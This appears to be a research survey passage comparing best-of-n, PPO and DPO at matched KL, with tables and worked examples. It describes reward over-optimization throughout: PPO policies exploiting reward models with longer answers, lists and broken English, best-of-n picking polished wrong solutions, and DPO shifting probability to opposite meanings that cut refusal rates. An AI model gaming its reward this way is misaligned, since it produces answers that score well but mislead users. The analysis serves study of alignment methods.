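An attempt to repeat the work on Anthropic-HH could not get DPO to beat its starting model reliably, using either the official code or a popular library. A weak baseline can therefore make a comparison unfair to DPO as easily as to PPO.

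### Where best-of-n fits

Gui and colleagues show that no policy can have a much higher win rate against the reference policy than best-of-n at equal KL, provided the score that ranks the answers also decides which answer wins. A trained model can therefore have a clear lead in win rate only if wins are decided by a score that ranks answers differently, as a gold reward usually does.

Gui and colleagues also trained a model to imitate best-of-8, using the best and worst of eight answers to each prompt. This method, BoNBoN, avoids drawing eight answers every time someone uses the model. On Anthropic-HH, they compared it with other trained methods by plotting win rate against average answer length. Best-of-8 won often with little change in length, and BoNBoN came close to it. The other methods changed length more to reach a similar win rate. Length is only one aspect of an answer, so this plot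 can't show which method wins more often at the same KL.

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) says numerous studies have shown that best-of-n can outperform trained methods. It cites experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which best-of-n peaked at a lower KL but PPO reached a higher peak, so which of the two is better depends on the KL.

Rafailov and colleagues (2023) compared DPO with best-of-128 on dialogue. Best-of-n had stopped improving by n = 128, a KL of 3.9 nats, and DPO did about as well or better according to GPT-4. The comparison doesn't include DPO's KL. They used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO because the public PPO model they tried did no better than an untuned one. It may be too weak a substitute, since PPO peaked higher than best-of-n in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

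Best-of-n would need about 3,000 samples per prompt to match the KL of the PPO model in the dialogue table above, and about 450,000 to match online DPO's.

### Why the results conflict

In the film-review test, DPO and PPO differed in both the loss and the source of the answers, so the test can't show which difference gave DPO its lead. When Tang and colleagues held the loss fixed, online training did better than offline training. When Wu and colleagues compared three online methods, the DPO loss reached the same proxy reward at a higher KL than P3O did. Neither result suggests that offline DPO has an inherent advantage. Poor optimization by PPO remains the most likely reason for DPO's lead on film reviews, especially since PPO lost even with the true reward.

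The task also matters. Tajwar and colleagues (2024), cited by Tang and colleagues, found that online training has no clear advantage in some cases, such as when the highest-reward answers are already well represented in the offline data. Film reviews may be close to this case. For summaries and helpful dialogue, a fixed dataset probably covers less of what a better model would write, and coverage theory predicts that offline methods do worse when coverage is lower.

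The range of KL may also contribute. PPO's KL targets on film reviews went no higher than 12. Offline training should do relatively well while the model still writes answers like those in its data, and its disadvantage should grow as the model moves further from them. However, none of these experiments varied the distance and the task separately.

On summaries, a well-tuned PPO model would probably beat offline DPO at equal KL, but this is an inference from tests of other online methods. None of the experiments here plots best-of-n, PPO and a DAA on one KL axis with one gold measure. The 2023 DPO paper tested all three methods but left best-of-n out of its KL plot.

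| Comparison | Setting | Measure of quality | Equal KL? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO and PPO (Rafailov and colleagues) | Film reviews | True reward | Yes | DPO higher throughout, but PPO poorly optimized |
| Online DPO and P3O (Wu and colleagues) | Summaries, dialogue | Proxy reward | Yes | P3O higher |
| PPO and P3O (Wu and colleagues) | Summaries, dialogue | Proxy reward | Yes | P3O higher |
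| Online and offline IPO (Tang and colleagues) | Four datasets | Gold preference model | Yes | Online generally higher, with higher peaks |
| Best-of-n and PPO (Gao and colleagues) | Broad instructions | Gold reward model | Yes | Best-of-n peaks sooner, PPO higher |
| Online and offline DPO (*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*) | Summaries | GPT-4o | No | Online higher by about six points |
| Offline DPO and PPO (Rafailov and colleagues) | Summaries | People and GPT-4 | No | DPO usually ahead, but one GPT-4 prompt favored PPO |
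| Offline DPO and best-of-128 (Rafailov and colleagues) | Dialogue | GPT-4 | No | DPO similar or better |

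## Which bad behaviors does each method produce?

Best-of-n tends to return polished wrong answers, such as a long mathematical solution with a mistake in the middle. PPO exaggerates traits that the reward model scores highly, including lists, length and copied passages. With enough optimization, it writes text that the reference policy would almost never produce. DPO also makes answers longer, and its loss can move probability to answers that mean the opposite of the preferred one. No experiment here measures the same fault under all three methods at equal KL, so some of these differences may only reflect different amounts of optimization.

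### Best-of-n: polished wrong answers

Best-of-n returns only answers sampled from the reference policy, and it multiplies an answer's probability by at most n. It can still make a rare fault much more common. If a share p of the reference policy's answers have some fault, at least one of n draws has it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the upper limit on the share of returned answers with that fault. A fault in one answer per thousand could appear in up to 1.6 percent of returned answers at n = 16 and up to 40 percent at n = 512.

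Yu and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct difference between Raymond's and David's amounts is 100 pounds. The solution that the reward model ranked first of 1,000 has numbered steps and equations, and correctly gives David's amount as 100 pounds. But it then halves David's amount instead of Sarah's to get Raymond's, which leads to a difference of −50 and, after taking the absolute value, a final answer of 50. On another problem, the reward model ranked a short, correct solution 976th. Choosing the best of 1,000 puts a policy 5.9 nats from the reference.

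They conclude that the reward model scores detailed answers highly whether or not they are correct. The two examples illustrate this, but because they were chosen, they can't show how common it is. Wrong reasoning also may not explain all of the fall in accuracy at large n. The laundry solution left out the final line the instructions asked for, and other returned solutions may have done the same. Accuracy on BigBench-Hard was 1.7 percent at n = 512. Many of those tasks are multiple-choice, so guessing would do better, which suggests that many of the returned solutions had no final answer in a form the scorer could read.

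Reward models have a similar fault when they rank code. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui and colleagues looked at six reward models whose top-scoring programs were correct less often than average. Wrong programs near the top of the ranking were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs for the same tasks and had three more lines. They were also slightly more likely to run without a syntax error and to include a description of the function, but 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or checks. When one reward model picked the best of n programs, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and then fell by 5.9 points by n = 32, or 2.5 nats. For three others, accuracy was highest at n = 1 and had fallen by between 7.6 and 17.1 points by n = 32.

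When Gui and colleagues ranked answers by wordiness instead of using a learned reward model, the wordiest eighth were correct less often than average on all five tasks, which included mathematics, science questions and instruction following. But learned reward models don't always favor long answers. In the one clear failure in mathematics, where the reward model was given the answer without the question, the 1 percent of answers it scored highest were about 3 percent shorter than the rest. They also contained fewer equations and were less likely to mark a final answer.

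The fault also depends on which model writes the answers. Yu and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as n increased. Gui and colleagues used the same reward model with solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points from its peak to n = 256, which could be due to chance. The two studies may also have used different scoring procedures.

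Different reward models rarely give the same answer the highest score. In the summarization tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, two 3-billion-parameter reward models with different pretraining seeds picked the same summary out of 64 only 26 percent of the time. Best-of-n will therefore probably have somewhat different faults with each reward model, even when the models are equally accurate on ordinary answers.

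### PPO: from lists to broken English

The most extreme examples come from Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 summarization experiments, which tested policies up to 250 nats from the reference. One over-optimized policy summarized unrelated Reddit posts in almost the same broken English. In two of its summaries, someone "stubbornly postponees" something, and both end with a profane demand to change a "policy". The summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts, which may be why the reward model kept scoring them highly.

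Best-of-n could not produce such text in practice. If the reference policy gave each of a summary's 40 tokens a probability of one in a hundred, the whole summary would have a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰, and best-of-n would need about 10⁸⁰ samples to find it. A trained policy that wrote the summary nearly every time would have a KL divergence of about 184 nats from the reference on that prompt, which is within the range these experiments covered.

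PPO shows milder faults long before that point. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five ways their PPO policies had drifted from both the reference policy and the preference data. They tracked each one during training with 770-million-parameter reward models, used singly and as an ensemble of five.

| Task | Change under PPO | Same trait in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Lists in about half of answers | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
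| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | Overlap with the post's wording doubled | Preferred summaries copied slightly more |
| News summaries | Summaries became shorter | No preference pairs used |
| News summaries | Fewer numbers | No preference pairs used |

For the news summaries, the reward measured factual consistency with the article. PPO can raise this reward by leaving things out, because a shorter summary with fewer figures makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Whether PPO lengthens or shortens answers therefore depends on the reward.

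The ensemble had the same faults as its members. Averaging helps when reward models make different mistakes, but all five scored these traits highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles are useful for flagging borderline answers but not answers far from the training data, where all the members can make the same mistake.

They plotted these traits against training steps rather than KL, but one can work out the least KL that such a change requires. Raising the share of answers with some trait from p to q takes at least

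q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) nats.

Raising the share of lists from 8 to 50 percent therefore requires at least 0.61 nats. Best-of-8, at 1.2 nats, could also return lists nearly half the time if its reward model always ranked them above other answers. These estimates assume that the reference policy wrote lists about as often as they appear in the preference data, which is plausible because it was fine-tuned on the preferred answers. So the lists aren't evidence that PPO can do something best-of-n can't.

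These faults also appeared while measured quality was still high. The summaries doubled in length at a KL penalty of 0.01, the same penalty at which the ensemble's policy got its best score from the larger reward model used as the judge. That model was trained on the same preferences as the proxy, so it may have scored long summaries too high as well. The dialogue runs used a penalty of 0.05, and a weaker penalty gave the ensemble's policy an even higher score.

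Length can account for much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers in the three settings they studied. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the supervised model. Some of that improvement may be real, since longer answers can contain more useful information, but the judge may also have been biased toward length.

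Changing the penalty can create new faults. In the runs by Çağatan and Akgün that rewarded variety instead of penalizing KL, each answer received a bonus of −(β/|y|) log π(y), where |y| is its length in tokens. Without the division by length, the model could have increased its bonus by writing more. Even with it, an answer whose tokens become ten times less likely on average gets an extra 2.3β, so the bonus favors unlikely text. A KL penalty instead lowers the reward for text that is more likely than it was under the reference policy.

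In the 1-billion-parameter model, the bonus rose in runs that over-optimized and fell in stable ones. A rising bonus means the model's tokens became less predictable, but it doesn't show what the summaries looked like. When Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the bonus, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably at a learning rate that had previously made it collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve at any setting. All their summaries stopped at 53 tokens, which left PPO little room to lengthen them as it usually does.

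### Length under direct methods

DPO can learn to favor longer answers even without a reward model. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that answers kept getting longer throughout DPO training, while their win rate eventually stopped improving. DPO also exaggerated the bias toward longer answers already present in the preference data.

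Rafailov and colleagues asked how closely the implicit reward follows length. They sampled answers to held-out prompts from each DPO-trained model and fitted

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = γ · |y| + error.

They then compared R², the share of variation that the fit explains, across model sizes and checkpoints. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. At every model size, it also explained more when the KL budget was small. They hypothesize that a model relies more on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or must stay close to the reference policy.

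Part of this relationship is arithmetic. Because log-ratios add up over tokens and average to the KL, a line through zero will usually slope upward even if training has not favored length at all. To see how large the effect could be, let m be the average KL per token, L the average length and V the variance of length. If tokens contribute independently and the two policies are close, each token's log-ratio has a variance of about 2m, and length alone gives

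R² ≈ mV / (mV + 2L).

With an average length of 40 tokens and a standard deviation of 15, the formula gives an R² of 0.22 at 0.1 nats per token and 0.58 at 0.5. The smallest model reached much higher KLs than the others, so this effect could explain some of its high R². It can't explain why R² was higher at small KL budgets, since the formula predicts a lower R² there. That result is better evidence that DPO relies on length early on.

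The obvious remedy is to charge for length. Park and colleagues subtract α for each token from the reward being maximized. Repeating the DPO derivation with this charge gives the loss

−log σ(β · log-ratio gap + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)).

A longer winner now starts with a margin in its favor, so the model learns less from that pair. At α = 0.01, the pair's initial weight in the update falls from 0.50 to 0.40 if the winner is 40 tokens longer than the loser, and rises to 0.60 if it is 40 tokens shorter.

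Rafailov and colleagues tested this length penalty on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. It changed the curve of win rate against KL but didn't remove the decline in win rate, and they suspect it may have made the decline worse. The penalized model did better after a correction for length, but worse than ordinary DPO at low KL. Excessive length is therefore one fault of over-optimized DPO models, but not the only cause of their decline.

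### Opposite meanings and repeated phrases

DPO can lower the probability of preferred answers, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* shows that the lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning. In the paper's simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes "Yes" much more likely.

A small model shows how this can happen. Give each word two features, negative meaning and emphasis. Let "No" have the values (0.8, 0), "Never" (1, 1) and "Yes" (−1, −0.5). Preferring "No" to "Never" pushes the model toward words that are slightly less negative and much less emphatic, a direction of (−0.2, −1). "Yes" fits that direction better than "No" does. A push of three units gives these probabilities:

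| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After training | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.68 |

The DPO loss falls because "No" goes from twice as likely as "Never" to 45 times as likely, but the model now usually answers "Yes". Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 1.1 nats.

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. By the formula above, a change of that size needs only 0.37 nats, so a small KL does not rule out such a drop. The researchers traced displacement to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations, and filtering out those pairs reduced it.

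Over-optimization also depends on the learning rate. Çağatan and Akgün trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with SimPO, the direct method that has no reference policy in its loss. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model over-optimized at every margin they tried, and the probabilities of the dataset's answers fell sharply. Larger margins, which demand a wider gap between the two answers, made this worse. SimPO worked well at a fifth of that rate.

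Training against rejected answers can also make a model repetitive. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a squeezing effect that follows from how a model turns scores into probabilities. Lowering the log-probability of a rejected token raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely token gains the most.

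If a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.149 and 0.001, and training pushes down the last one, a single step of size 2 raises the first token to 0.76 and lowers the second to 0.16 and the third to 0.08. The model becomes much more predictable even though the rejected token had almost no probability to lose. Pushing down the first token with a step of the same size would instead lower it to 0.31 and raise all the others.

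Ren and Sutherland suggest this is why models can start repeating simple phrases after DPO. The effect should be strongest in offline DPO, where the rejected answers may be ones the current model almost never writes. PPO and online DPO also lower the probability of some answers, but the model sampled those answers itself, so they were usually fairly likely beforehand.

### Which faults come from the data?

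A bias in the preference data can affect all three methods, because the reward model and the DPO loss both learn from the same pairs. Length is the clearest case. Suppose that length and proxy reward follow a joint normal distribution among the reference policy's answers, with correlation ρ. The tilted policy at K nats then lengthens the average answer by

ρ√(2K) standard deviations.

With ρ = 0.3, the tilted policy lengthens answers by about 0.8 standard deviations at 3.2 nats, the KL of best-of-64, and best-of-64 itself lengthens them by about 0.7. At 50 nats, the tilted policy lengthens them by 3 standard deviations, which doubles the average length if the standard deviation is a third of it. The same reward model could therefore make answers only somewhat longer under best-of-n and twice as long under PPO, even if the methods differed only in their KL from the starting policy. But in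 the comparison of online methods on dialogue described earlier, answers became shorter under both PPO and online DPO.

The reward models' preference for lists is harder to attribute to the data. When only one answer in a pair was a list, labelers chose it about half the time. The models must have learned to favor lists indirectly, perhaps because lists share some other trait with good answers, such as an orderly structure. Checking the preference data for obvious biases would not have revealed this preference.

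Likelihood displacement and squeezing come from the DPO loss and the way the network generalizes, and they can occur even if every label is correct. Broken English requires both a faulty score and a method that can move the model far enough from its starting point to exploit the fault.

In this table, "KL matched" means that the experiment compared the fault with another method's at the same KL.

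| Method | Fault | Evidence | KL matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Detailed but wrong mathematical solutions | An example from Yu and colleagues, and falling accuracy | No; 5.9 nats for the example |
| Best-of-n | Polished but wrong programs | Comparison of wrong programs by Gui and colleagues | No; up to 2.5 nats |
| PPO | Broken, repetitive English | Sample summaries from Stiennon and colleagues | No; tests reached 250 nats |
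| PPO | More lists, length and copying | Measurements by Eisenstein and colleagues | No; plotted by training step |
| PPO | Short news summaries with fewer numbers | Measurements by Eisenstein and colleagues | No; plotted by training step |
| DPO | Growing length | Park and colleagues | No |
| DPO | Implicit reward tied to length | Regression by Rafailov and colleagues | No; compared only across DPO models |
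| DPO with a length penalty | Win rate still declines | Win-rate curves by Rafailov and colleagues | Yes, but only with ordinary DPO |
| DPO | Answers with the opposite meaning | Fall in refusals found by Razin and colleagues | No |
| DPO | Repeated phrases | Squeezing effect described by Ren and Sutherland | No |
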